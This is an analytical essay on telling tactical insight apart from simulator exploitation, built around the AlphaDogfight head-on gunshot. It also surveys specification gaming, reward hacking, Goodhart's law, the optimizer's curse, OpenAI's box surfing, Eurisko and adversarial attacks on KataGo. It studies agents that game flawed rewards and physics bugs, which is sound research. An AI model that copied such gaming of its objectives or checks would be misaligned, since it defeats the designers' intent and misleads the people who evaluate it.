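It is unclear from the published accounts whether the simulator penalised collisions. Pope and colleagues don't include collisions in their list of ways to lose health, and DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory built the simulator, mention neither collisions nor debris. The scoring zone ended at 500 feet, the same distance as the training rule, but apparently nothing discouraged an agent from flying closer.

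If the simulator did leave out debris, some of its victories unrealistically left the shooter undamaged. In a perfectly aimed pass with both aircraft flying at 350 knots, the shooter has less than half a second to avoid the wreckage, which is still coming towards it at nearly 600 feet per second. Even with the idealised turn, the shooter would move only about 34 feet in that time.

Real bullets would also make mutual destruction more likely. In the simulator, an aircraft stopped doing damage as soon as it lost. In a real head-on exchange at 1,000 feet, an aircraft that had been firing would still have about 20 rounds in the air when it was hit. With real guns, many of Heron's narrow wins over Lockheed Martin might have ended with both aircraft lost. The fights against Banger were different because he never got a valid shot.

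One good defense of the tactic is that a real gun might make the very close passes unnecessary. A shooter with excellent aim could fire a short burst from around 2,000 feet and turn away at 1,500, which would leave it more than 200 feet from the target's path when they passed. Head-on shots might therefore still work in a simulator with a more realistic gun, even if risking a collision was no longer worthwhile.

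The other reply is that an uncrewed aircraft doesn't have to come home. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, told the Center for Public Integrity that software-flown aircraft could be sacrificed to draw fire away from people. An air force might willingly trade a cheap drone for an enemy's crewed fighter. By contrast, Justin Mock, the F-16 pilot who commentated on the final, told Peterson (2020), in *Rise of the Machines?*, that for a pilot in combat the point is to do the job and "come back home to our families". But both aims require an accurate count of losses. A commander willing to lose the drone still needs to know that it will probably be lost, and a simulator without collisions or debris would record it as surviving.

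### What the agent knew and the pilot felt

Lee, the F-35 instructor, told Sandboxx News that perceiving what the adversary is doing is the hardest part of a dogfight. He watches for tiny changes in the direction of the other aircraft's lift, which show where it will go next. The simulator gave the agent the opponent's orientation and its rate of change without error, so the agent didn't have to detect these changes by eye as Lee does.

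Price thinks that supplying an agent with data of that quality in a real fight would be a large undertaking and is "still a bit in the future". This objection holds, and it matters for the head-on shot because that shot leaves little time to correct a mistake. If a sensor misreports the target's direction by a quarter of a degree, the aim shifts by nearly 9 feet at a range of 2,000 feet, enough to send most of a real gun's bullets past the fuselage. The simulator's cone, which extended 1 degree to each side, would have hidden this error almost completely. Perfect information and the wide cone can each hide the effect of removing the other, so correcting only one of them could make the tactic look more robust than it is.

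Banger's view of the fight was also unfamiliar to him. GTRI (2020), the research institute whose team finished sixth, points out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality, and that the result might have been different in surroundings they knew. Its engineer Eric Squires still saw Heron's success with head-on shots as evidence of how much its agent had learned on its own. He says fighter pilots had told the institute's researchers in interviews that winning depends on getting behind the opponent and staying there.

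The objection about the headset is a fair criticism of the match between human and machine. It applies much less to the head-on shot, since Heron's agent used the same tactic to beat other programs, which didn't use headsets.

Some press accounts exaggerated how fast the agent reacted. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote of adjustments on a "nanosecond level", but Heron's agent changed its commands about ten times a second. That is still quick by human standards, and it would be a real advantage in a two-second pass. A computer in an actual aircraft would have the same advantage if its sensors could keep up.

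The simulator's lack of physical strain helped only Banger, since software feels no G in a real aircraft either. Peterson notes that the simulated jet stayed within the limits of a crewed F-16, so the agent did not win by making turns that no pilot could survive. Strain may help explain why software would win a long turning fight, but it has little bearing on a two-second exchange of gunfire, because a head-on shot needs little hard turning until after the firing.

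### Javorsek's suspicion

Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, had welcomed the agents' forbidden shots, but Pressman quotes him as saying that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". He also told The Next Web that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". A simulation can only produce the failures its builders have included, so a tactic that would fail in reality for some other reason looks like a success.

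Javorsek also thought the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, and he said the fights had included "some peculiar behaviors". He didn't name an artefact, but several known features of the simulator are candidates: a scoring cone much wider than a stream of bullets, instant damage, noise-free data about the target aircraft and, apparently, no penalty for flying through it. Squires, speaking for GTRI, praised the virtual environment for showing that teams could build AI "that can exploit an environment", the same ability that worried Javorsek.

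The training rules and the freedom from physical strain don't belong on that list. The rules explain why Banger was unprepared, but enforcing them in the simulator would have made it less like a war, even though it would have matched a practice fight more closely. An uncrewed aircraft really would be free from physical strain.

Correcting the simulator's unrealistic features would have mixed effects on head-on attacks. A narrower stream of bullets, a realistic flight time and imperfect sensors would all make the head-on shot harder, and collisions and debris would make it riskier. But the greater power of a real cannon would help an accurate shooter, who could kill from further away and turn aside sooner, and a proper calculation of lead would hurt side shots more than head-on ones. The net effect depends heavily on how precisely Heron's agent aimed, which can't be determined from the 5–0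 score.

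## What is the difference between a tactical insight and the exploitation of a simulator?

A tactical insight is a tactic that would still beat the usual ones if someone corrected the simulator's errors. A tactic exploits the simulator when its advantage depends on those errors. Many surprising tactics owe only part of their advantage to the errors, so it helps to ask how much would remain after the corrections.

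### A testable definition

The definition needs four scores. An evaluator scores the new tactic and the best conventional alternative in the simulator, then scores both again in the real task. The score could be the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The part of the advantage that counts as insight is then

insight share = (R_new − R_old) / (S_new − S_old)

Here S is a score in the simulator, R is a score in the real task, and "old" means the best conventional tactic.

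Suppose the new tactic scores 0.8 in the simulator and the conventional one 0.3, an advantage of 0.5. In real combat they would score 0.4 and 0.2, an advantage of 0.2. The insight share is 0.2/0.5, or 40%, and the other 60% of the advantage came from the simulator's errors. A share of zero means that the whole advantage came from those errors, and a negative share means that the new tactic would do worse than the conventional one in real combat. The share can also exceed 100% if the simulator understates the new tactic's advantage.

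The formula includes the conventional tactic because a simulator can overstate how well every tactic performs. If the simulated engine is slightly too powerful, both scores may rise by the same amount, and subtracting one from the other cancels the error. Errors matter when they favour one tactic over the other. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (2025) applies a similar idea to training. Its method adjusts a simulator's settings to improve how well an agent trained in it performs in the real world, rather than to make the simulator accurate in every respect.

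The evaluator also has to say what the real task is. A head-on attack might destroy its target 60% of the time and lose the shooter 50% of the time, while conventional flying destroys the target 40% of the time and loses the shooter 30% of the time. Each tactic can be scored as the expected value destroyed minus the expected value lost, with the target worth 1. If both aircraft are equally valuable, each tactic scores 0.1, so they are equally good. If the physics stays the same but the shooter is a drone worth a tenth as much as its target, the attack scores 0.55 and conventional flying scores 0.37, so the attack is clearly better.

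*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the closest formal precedent, a definition of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a stand-in measure but badly on what its designers wanted. The stand-in must correlate with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, called the base policy. Hacking occurs if an agent trained to maximise the stand-in does worse on the true goal than the base policy does. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible stand-in for short journey times as long as the cars drive much as people do, but an agent trained to maximise average speed increased total commuting time.

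In the notation above, Laidlaw and colleagues count a tactic as hacking if R_new is below R_old. A tactic that loses 90% of its simulated advantage but stays slightly ahead of conventional flying would therefore not count. They wanted a threshold because a merely mediocre result didn't seem bad enough to call hacking. But an air force that accepted a dangerous tactic for the sake of a large advantage would care very much about losing 90% of it, which is a reason to also measure the share of the advantage that is lost.

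### Where a surprising win can come from

A surprising win in a simulator can come from errors in the physics, flaws in the scoring rules, unequal information or reflexes, or human conventions that the winner ignores. Only wins from the first two are plainly exploitation.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but exploited the simulator's physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. In the AlphaDogfight simulator, the gun did damage instantly and flying through the opponent apparently carried no penalty. An advantage that depends on either would disappear with real aircraft.

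A flawed scoring rule can produce the wrong behavior even when the simulated physics is perfect. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the red block upside down and left it on the table. The trials' damage formula was a similarly flawed scoring rule, because it gave full damage even when the aim was off by nearly a degree.

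An advantage in information or reflexes is harder to classify. The case for calling it exploitation is that the agents received perfect data, which no fighter's sensors supply, so an advantage built on those data depends on the simulator leaving out the limits of real sensors.

The counterargument is that superhuman aim is a real ability of the software, not an exploit. Air forces buy radars and computers because they do things people can't. If real sensors could supply good enough data, an aircraft flown by the agent would shoot better than one flown by a person.

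Each argument is right about part of the advantage. The agent used its data skillfully, but the quality of that data was an assumption built into the simulator. An evaluator could separate the two by giving the agent data with the errors and delays of a real sensor. Any advantage that remained would be genuine, but it would depend on that combination of software and sensor. The same tactic might be useless in the F-16 of 2020 and excellent in a later aircraft, and a human pilot who copied it might gain nothing.

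Departing from human convention is closest to what people usually mean by insight. An agent that doesn't follow pilots' training rules might find something that pilots had missed. But a convention can also reflect facts that the simulator leaves out. If the simulator doesn't model debris, an agent that ignores the 500-foot separation rule is exploiting that omission, even though it may seem to have only broken a habit.

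Surprise is also a real advantage, though it may not last. R_new is probably higher against an enemy who has never seen a head-on gunshot than against one who practises the defence every week.

### Why training finds the simulator's errors

A tactic can score well in a simulator because it is good or because the simulator's errors happen to favour it. Training keeps whatever scores well, so it keeps both kinds of tactic. Even if the errors are random and favour no tactic on average, they will usually have raised the score of the top-scoring tactic.

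Suppose an agent tries several tactics, each of which would win 50% of real fights. The simulator gets each win rate wrong by a random amount, too high as often as too low, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The agent keeps the tactic with the highest simulated win rate.

| Equally good tactics tried | Average simulated win rate of the top scorer | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
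| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 50% |
| 30 | 70% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 50% |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their figures for up to ten options in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the figure for 30. The last row follows from the same bell curve. The bias comes entirely from choosing the highest estimate, since no individual estimate is biased.

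Call the tactic with the highest simulated score the favourite, and the tactic that is truly best the champion. The favourite's simulated score is at least as high as the champion's, and its true value is no higher. The simulator's error, meaning the simulated score minus the true value, is therefore at least as large for the favourite as for the champion. Because the errors are fair, the champion's error averages zero, so the favourite's averages zero or more.

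The effect is strongest when all the tactics are equally good, but it is still strong when one really is better. If one of ten tactics would win 60% of fights and the other nine 50%, the better one gets the top score only about a third of the time. Otherwise, one of the others comes first because error raised its score.

Simulator errors do less damage when they affect different tactics in the same way. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner usually looks better than it is. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's estimate is no longer biased. The error from a slightly overpowered engine, which is harmless under the definition,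 cancels in the same way.

The problem is worse when the simulator's errors are larger for some tactics than for others. Suppose all ten tactics are equally good, and the simulator is accurate to about 5 points for nine conventional ones and to 20 points for an unusual one. The unusual tactic then comes first more than a third of the time, instead of a tenth, and when it does, the simulator has overrated it by about 20 points on average. Simulators probably do have larger errors for unusual tactics, because their builders check the situations they expect, and few would think to check what happens when two fighters keep shooting until they nearly collide.

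In robotics, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the effect "simulation optimization bias" and define it as

bias = E[max Ĵ(θ)] − max E[J(θ)] ≥ 0

Here θ is the agent's adjustable settings, and J is its true performance in a randomly drawn version of the world. Ĵ is its average performance over the versions in the simulator, and E is an average over the random draws. The first term is the best score training can find in the simulator, and the second is the best any agent could achieve on average. The bias shrinks as training includes more versions of the world.

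Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin added random noise to the starting positions in training so that their agent wouldn't fit itself too closely to a few of them. But every fight used the same simulated gun, so the agent could always learn that gun's errors.

Real experience could correct a simulator's overestimate of a tactic, but only if somebody tries the tactic. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) points out that if a model estimates each action's value separately, it keeps the simulator's estimate for any action that nobody takes in reality. For example, the rule that keeps pilots from practising head-on gunshots prevents an air force from collecting the data that would show whether the simulator was wrong about them.

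### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

AI researchers call the general problem specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They include both the reward and the training environment in the specification, so by their definition, a false assumption about bullets is the same kind of mistake as a badly written reward for stacking blocks.

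An older name for this, Goodhart's law, comes from economics. Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the familiar version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

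David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four versions, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In the causal version, someone raises a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't affect it, so the goal doesn't improve. In the adversarial version, other people game the measure. The regressional and extremal versions matter most for a simulator.

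Regressional Goodhart is the selection effect in the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone: tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person is unlikely to be the best player. The usual remedy is to mark high scores down. If true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of t, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of e, the best estimate for a tactic is

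50% + (simulated win rate − 50%) × t² / (t² + e²)

When t and e are equal, a tactic that wins 70% of its simulated fights should have an estimated real win rate of 60%. Ben-Haim notes that this kind of correction is difficult because it requires knowing the distributions. Nobody has a catalogue of real head-on gunfights between jets that could be used to estimate t or e.

Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. Training pushes the agent into situations where the measure and the goal no longer correlate, although they did in ordinary ones. Pointing the nose at the enemy generally helps in a dogfight, and guns are generally more effective at shorter range. An agent that keeps its nose on an oncoming aircraft until they are 500 feet apart takes both to an extreme that may get it killed.

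The damage also depends on how often the simulator makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* treats a score as the true value plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the damage is small. But if huge errors are common enough compared with huge differences in true value, then among the top options, those with higher scores tend to have lower true value. A serious simulator bug is a huge error of this kind. It may affect only one manoeuvre in a million, but training can try millions of manoeuvres and keep that one.

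### Why strangeness is a poor guide

Pilots noticed the head-on shots because they looked wrong. That was a good reason to investigate them, but not enough to conclude that the agent was exploiting the simulator, because a tactical insight that experts had overlooked would also look wrong to them.

A tactic can also look normal and still depend on the simulator's errors. For example, an agent might be 1,500 feet behind an opponent, flying at the same speed, when the opponent begins a 9 G turn. If the agent kept its nose exactly on the opponent, most spectators would admire the textbook position. But a real bullet would take about 0.44 seconds to arrive, and by then the target would have moved about 28 feet to the side. The shot would miss, yet the simulator would award 0.6 damage per second, as it did for any hit at that range.

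Laidlaw and colleagues show that a penalty for straying too far from the base policy can prevent reward hacking and still allow some improvement. For an air force, the base policy would be conventional flying. The penalty is a sensible precaution, but a strong enough one would also have kept an agent from discovering a good tactic that pilots never use.

In 2020, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued more broadly against dismissing what looks like a machine's mistake. He was writing about adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a neural network gives a completely different answer. In a well-known case, a network identified a panda as a gibbon. Many researchers concluded that the networks were responding to meaningless noise.

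Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a second network only on altered images with labels that looked wrong. The network classified ordinary photographs correctly, although it had never seen a correctly labelled one. So the patterns that people couldn't see contained information about the real objects.

Buckner argued that such patterns might be real features of the world or artefacts, meaning systematic effects of how an instrument interacts with the world. An artefact can mislead people and still be useful once they understand it. For example, the Doppler effect makes a passing train's horn seem to change pitch, which could fool a naive listener, but weather forecasters use the same effect to measure the speed of an approaching storm. Buckner concluded that researchers should neither discard such patterns nor trust them until they know where the patterns come from.

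Eric Wallace, a computer scientist, replied that the wrong labels in Ilyas's experiment came from the first network, so they could have passed on what that network had learned from correctly labelled images. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but answered that the labels could have passed on only the subtle patterns. Ilyas also conceded to Communications of the ACM that the patterns, though useful and representative, are easy to subvert. That would be a serious weakness in combat, where opponents look for ways to subvert any tactic that works.

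Another problem with applying Buckner's argument to the trials is that Heron's agent succeeded in the same simulator it was trained in. Ilyas tested his second network on photographs of real things, so its success was evidence about the world. Buckner suggests triangulation, or checking whether the same pattern turns up under very different methods. Heron and Lockheed Martin both arrived at the head-on shot, so the tactic is unlikely to have been a quirk of one team's training. But they used the same simulated gun, so their agreement is very weak evidence about a real one.

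An agent that faithfully pursues its reward can find either an insight or an exploit, so the tactic can't be defended on the grounds that the agent learned to win fights, as its designers wanted. The agent that flipped the Lego block also did exactly what its reward encouraged. Krakovna and colleagues blame such results on the specification, not on a flaw in the learning algorithm.

They go further and put the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the surprising move that helped the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. This seems right if an observer has only the agent's behaviour and its score. A comparison with the real task adds the missing information, when such a comparison is possible. It is easy in Go because a computer can reproduce the rules exactly, but in air combat most of the work is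 estimating R_new and R_old.

### Dividing up the head-on gunshot

The head-on attack combines several choices, which don't all depend on the same errors in the simulator. The agent shoots at the first merge instead of manoeuvring to get behind the opponent. It then holds its aim until the aircraft nearly collide.

Continuing to aim at the opponent for so long looks like exploitation, at least for an aircraft that is meant to return. In a perfectly aimed pass with both aircraft flying at 350 knots, about 64% of the simulated damage comes from inside 1,500 feet, where a real shooter would already need to be turning away. If the simulator destroyed both aircraft in a collision, the risk of colliding would far outweigh the benefit of inflicting most of that damage.

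The early shot might still work after the corrections. If the agent fires while the range closes from 2,000 to 1,500 feet and then turns away, it has 0.42 seconds to fire, assuming the same speeds. A real gun at its full rate would fire about 42 rounds in that time. The table compares the damage in the simulator with the number of rounds that would hit, under the earlier assumptions about target size and bullet scatter.

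| Constant error in aim | Damage in the simulator | Real rounds that hit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 17 |
| 0.1 degrees | 0.21 | 14 |
| 0.25 degrees | 0.21 | 4 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0.21 | almost none |

The simulator undervalued this burst for a very accurate shooter. It took away a fifth of the target's health, but 14 explosive shells would probably destroy a fighter. If the shooter's aim was off by half a degree, a real burst would have done none of the simulated damage. The value of the early shot therefore depends on the agent's aim and on the sensors that guide it, which again raises the question of unequal information.

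These figures cover only the new tactic's side of the comparison. A real gun would also make an accurate shooter more dangerous from behind, which raises R_old, and an opponent with equally good aim could fire the same early burst, which lowers R_new. An insight share for the head-on gunshot would have to include both effects, and would differ between the short burst and the full attack that Heron's agent flew.

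## How was the question settled in other games and simulators?

In most of these cases, people settled the question by finding the error in the simulator, changing the rules, or training an opponent to beat the winner. They have also taught surprising tactics to human players, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can learn an exploit as well as an insight. Some exploits were obvious to anyone who watched a recording, but one weakness in a Go program that professionals used for practice went unnoticed for about three years.

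### Errors that somebody found in the code

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a program to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls the braking pressure on them. Feldt used digital evolution, which scores many candidate programs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. He expected it to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

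Feldt could find no mistake in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. When a force was too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over and sometimes became zero. A program that braked with enormous force could therefore get a perfect score for keeping the force on the aircraft and its pilot low.

Feldt's story is one of 32 first-hand accounts by researchers collected in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). Digital evolution differs from reinforcement learning, but both methods keep whatever scores well, so both find a simulator's errors.

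In several of the stories, simulated creatures gained energy from errors in the simulator. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks to swim. His simulator used a simple approximation of motion within each small time step, which worked well for ordinary movement. But when a creature twitched a small body part very quickly, the errors added up and drove it through the water at impossible speeds. Other creatures evolved to knock two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims corrected both faults, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

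Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate across the floor. The researchers had to increase the damping, set a minimum size and change how the simulator chose its time step.

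These cases are easy to classify because somebody found the mechanism, and in Sims's case the trick also disappeared after the repair. But one repair isn't always enough. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The best-scoring arrangement had every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the new best-scoring arrangement broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

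An error can also survive for a long time in software that many people use. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a program to play the Atari game Q*bert. When the program finished the first level in a particular sequence, the game failed to move on to the next level, and the program collected points almost without limit. This raised the record for such programs from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. After decades of public play, the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

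The Q*bert bug is harder to classify than Feldt's overflow, because Q*bert exists only as software. For someone who only wants the highest score, using the bug is an excellent strategy. It counts as an exploit only if the task is to play the game as its designers intended.

### Strange solutions that passed the checks

Lehman and colleagues also collected cases in which researchers suspected a bug and were wrong. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a signal-routing program that seemed to have too few rules to work. He and his colleagues tested it on every possible input, expecting to expose an error in the scoring, but it passed every time. The program needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them. Exhaustive testing settled the matter, but it was possible only because the task had a limited number of inputs, whereas a dogfight has far too many possible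 positions to test.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved real two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook design steers towards the light with small corrections, but many of their robots got there by spinning in loops. Although spinning looked inefficient, it still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook design could not correct itself quickly enough. It also coped better with small differences between robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. The odd behaviour kept working when conditions changed, which was evidence that it was an insight.

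A solution that works on real hardware may not work under other conditions. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of his laboratory. When he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because it was using some electromagnetic effect between the parts. No simulator was involved, so the circuit was not exploiting a simulation error, but it still depended on conditions that a user would not expect to matter.

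### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

OpenAI trained agents by self-play to play hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended only on whether the seekers could see a hider. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes the series of tactics and countermeasures that resulted.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts by locking boxes in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the forts. The hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the yard and locking them there before the seekers could move. The researchers did not expect any new strategies after that.

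After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. Bowen Baker said in Quanta Magazine that the team had been "definitely surprised" by this box surfing. It worked because an agent moved by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allowed this whether or not the agent was touching the ground. If the agent held on to a box underneath it, the box moved too. A person who tried this would have only the box to push against.

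Some of the agents' tricks with the ramps depended more directly on faulty physics. According to OpenAI's list, repeated by the technology news site Packt Hub, hiders used errors in how the simulator handled contact to remove ramps from the yard, and seekers launched themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI wrote in its post that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

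Box surfing appeared late in training. A developer who stopped once the hiders had learned to lock the ramps would have seen only sensible tactics and might have concluded that the simulator was sound. The length of training therefore affects which simulator errors are found, as well as how well the agents play.

Repeating the training didn't expose the error either. The same six stages, including box surfing, appeared when Baker and colleagues reduced the teams to one hider and one seeker, when they fixed the number and shape of the boxes, and when they gave each agent a separate neural network. None of these changes affected the movement rule that box surfing depended on.

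The error also changed how the hiders played. They learned to lock every box before building their fort, which defended well against an attack that could not happen in reality. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. An evaluator who studied only the hiders would have seen them break no laws of physics, and their habit of locking unused boxes would have looked like excessive caution.

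### Eurisko's two wins

In June 1981, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University had his program Eurisko design a fleet for *Traveller: The Trillion Credit Squadron*, a spaceship wargame with several hundred rules. The fleet won that year's national tournament over the July 4 weekend. According to an abstract quoted in the forum discussion *Rules and Game Conventions*, the tournament was single-elimination and had six rounds.

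A listing posted by collins355 in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* shows 96 ships in Eurisko's design, 75 of them identical armoured missile ships. *Hobby Pages* (2025) puts these ships at about 11,000 tonnes each, compared with 75,000 for conventional dreadnoughts. Most of the fleet were "rocks", with hulls made from asteroids. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* quotes the writer Eric Drexler's account that the other contestants laughed at the fleet and then lost to it. Lenat said that nobody connected with the program had ever played the game or seen it played. Like Heron's agent, Eurisko did not have to unlearn a human tradition.

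In the winter after the win, Housman (1982), one of the people running tournaments, explained why such fleets did so well. The draft *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* listed loopholes in the rules. Missiles cost and weighed nothing, and their launchers never ran out. Some ships were statistically impossible to hit once players had applied all the modifiers. Some games had gone on for more than 400 turns without a result. Housman wanted to limit each launcher to ten missiles and give every attack at least a slight chance of doing damage.

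The unlimited missiles resemble the AlphaDogfight gun, which never ran out of ammunition. Eurisko's fleet suited these rules well and probably owed much of its advantage to them. *Hobby Pages* reports that the 1981 runner-up had a similar fleet of many small, heavily armoured ships, which would also have beaten the conventional fleets. A human player had apparently reached much the same idea from the same rulebook.

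The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and Eurisko won again. This second win tested Eurisko's ability to design fleets, not the 1981 fleet. *Hobby Pages* describes the second fleet as almost the opposite of the first. It still had many ships, but they were fast and unarmoured. The compiler could not find the fleet list, so this description may be unreliable. If it is correct, the second win suggests that heavy armour had been a good choice only under the 1981 rules. Entering the old fleet, unchanged, under the new rules would have tested more directly whether it had relied on an exploit.

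The second win shows that Lenat's method could find a winning design under more than one set of rules. The program's share of the credit is less clear. According to the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, Lenat attributed 60% of the result to himself and 40% to Eurisko. He may also have had time to prepare for the rule changes. The surviving copy of Housman's draft is in a computer directory labelled with Lenat's initials, although the draft doesn't show which proposals the organisers adopted.

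Whether Eurisko found an insight depends on what the task was. Its tactics carried over perfectly from Lenat's computer to games against people, so they were an insight if the task was to win the tournament. But if the game was supposed to represent a plausible war in space, weightless missiles were an error that Eurisko exploited. The organisers seem to have tired of the problem, and in 1983, according to *Hobby Pages*, they asked Lenat not to take part.

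### Move 37 and the chess lessons

A flight simulator's equations only approximate a real aircraft, so an agent can master them and still learn something false about the aircraft. Go and chess don't have this problem because a computer can reproduce their rules exactly.

This makes AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016 much easier to defend. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones, where professionals would normally expect it to give away too much territory. The move astonished Lee and the commentators. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) says people still discuss it as an example of knowledge unique to a machine.

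AlphaGo won that game, but a single win doesn't prove that any one move was good. AlphaGo also played baffling moves in the fourth game, and those were mistakes that helped Lee win. The better argument for move 37 is that other people can check it by having strong programs play out the same position many times, with and without the move, under exactly the rules that AlphaGo used. No hidden fact about the world could overturn the result, although a program that shared AlphaGo's blind spots could still misjudge the position.

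Schut and colleagues went further and tried to teach a machine's ideas to people. They searched the neural network of AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess by playing against itself, for patterns that corresponded to plans in its games. They kept the patterns that contained information missing from human games and that they could teach to another AI agent. They turned these patterns into puzzles for four grandmasters, three of whom had ratings of 2700 to 2800, near the top of the world rankings.

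Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles without help. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. The paper reports percentages, and the table gives the corresponding numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
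| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. That is encouraging, but the fourth grandmaster gained only one puzzle, and no comparison group tried both sets without the lesson. The second set may have been easier, since Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty varied.

The experiment also counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's move, so it measured how well grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero, not whether they won more games. If AlphaZero had been wrong about a position, a grandmaster who repeated its mistake would have scored a point.

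The explanations are probably better evidence than the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move had weakened the position around Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained why the pawn mattered.

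Once people can state the reason for a tactic, they can check it without trusting the program's score. A chess player can put the pawn back on its original square and see whether the sacrifice still works. In the line Schut and colleagues give, the sacrifice fails and White loses because the pawn is no longer weak.

### The attackers that beat KataGo

Exact rules don't guarantee that an agent plays well in every position. KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and became much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it. Each attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

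The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that chose its moves without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, a few of the attacker's scattered stones were enough to stop KataGo's large territory from counting. Human players would normally agree that these stones were dead and remove them. So even in Go, whether a trick wins can depend on the scoring rules the programmers choose.

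Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by preventing KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. The researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired program, and it found a weakness unrelated to scoring. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until one move before the capture.

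The second attacker won 95.7% of its games against the repaired KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it far stronger than the best humans. When the original KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet both attackers lost to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues used these results as evidence of an exploit. A program that was simply better at Go than KataGo would have beaten the amateurs too.

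People could learn the ring attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. Other players have since used it against several other Go programs.

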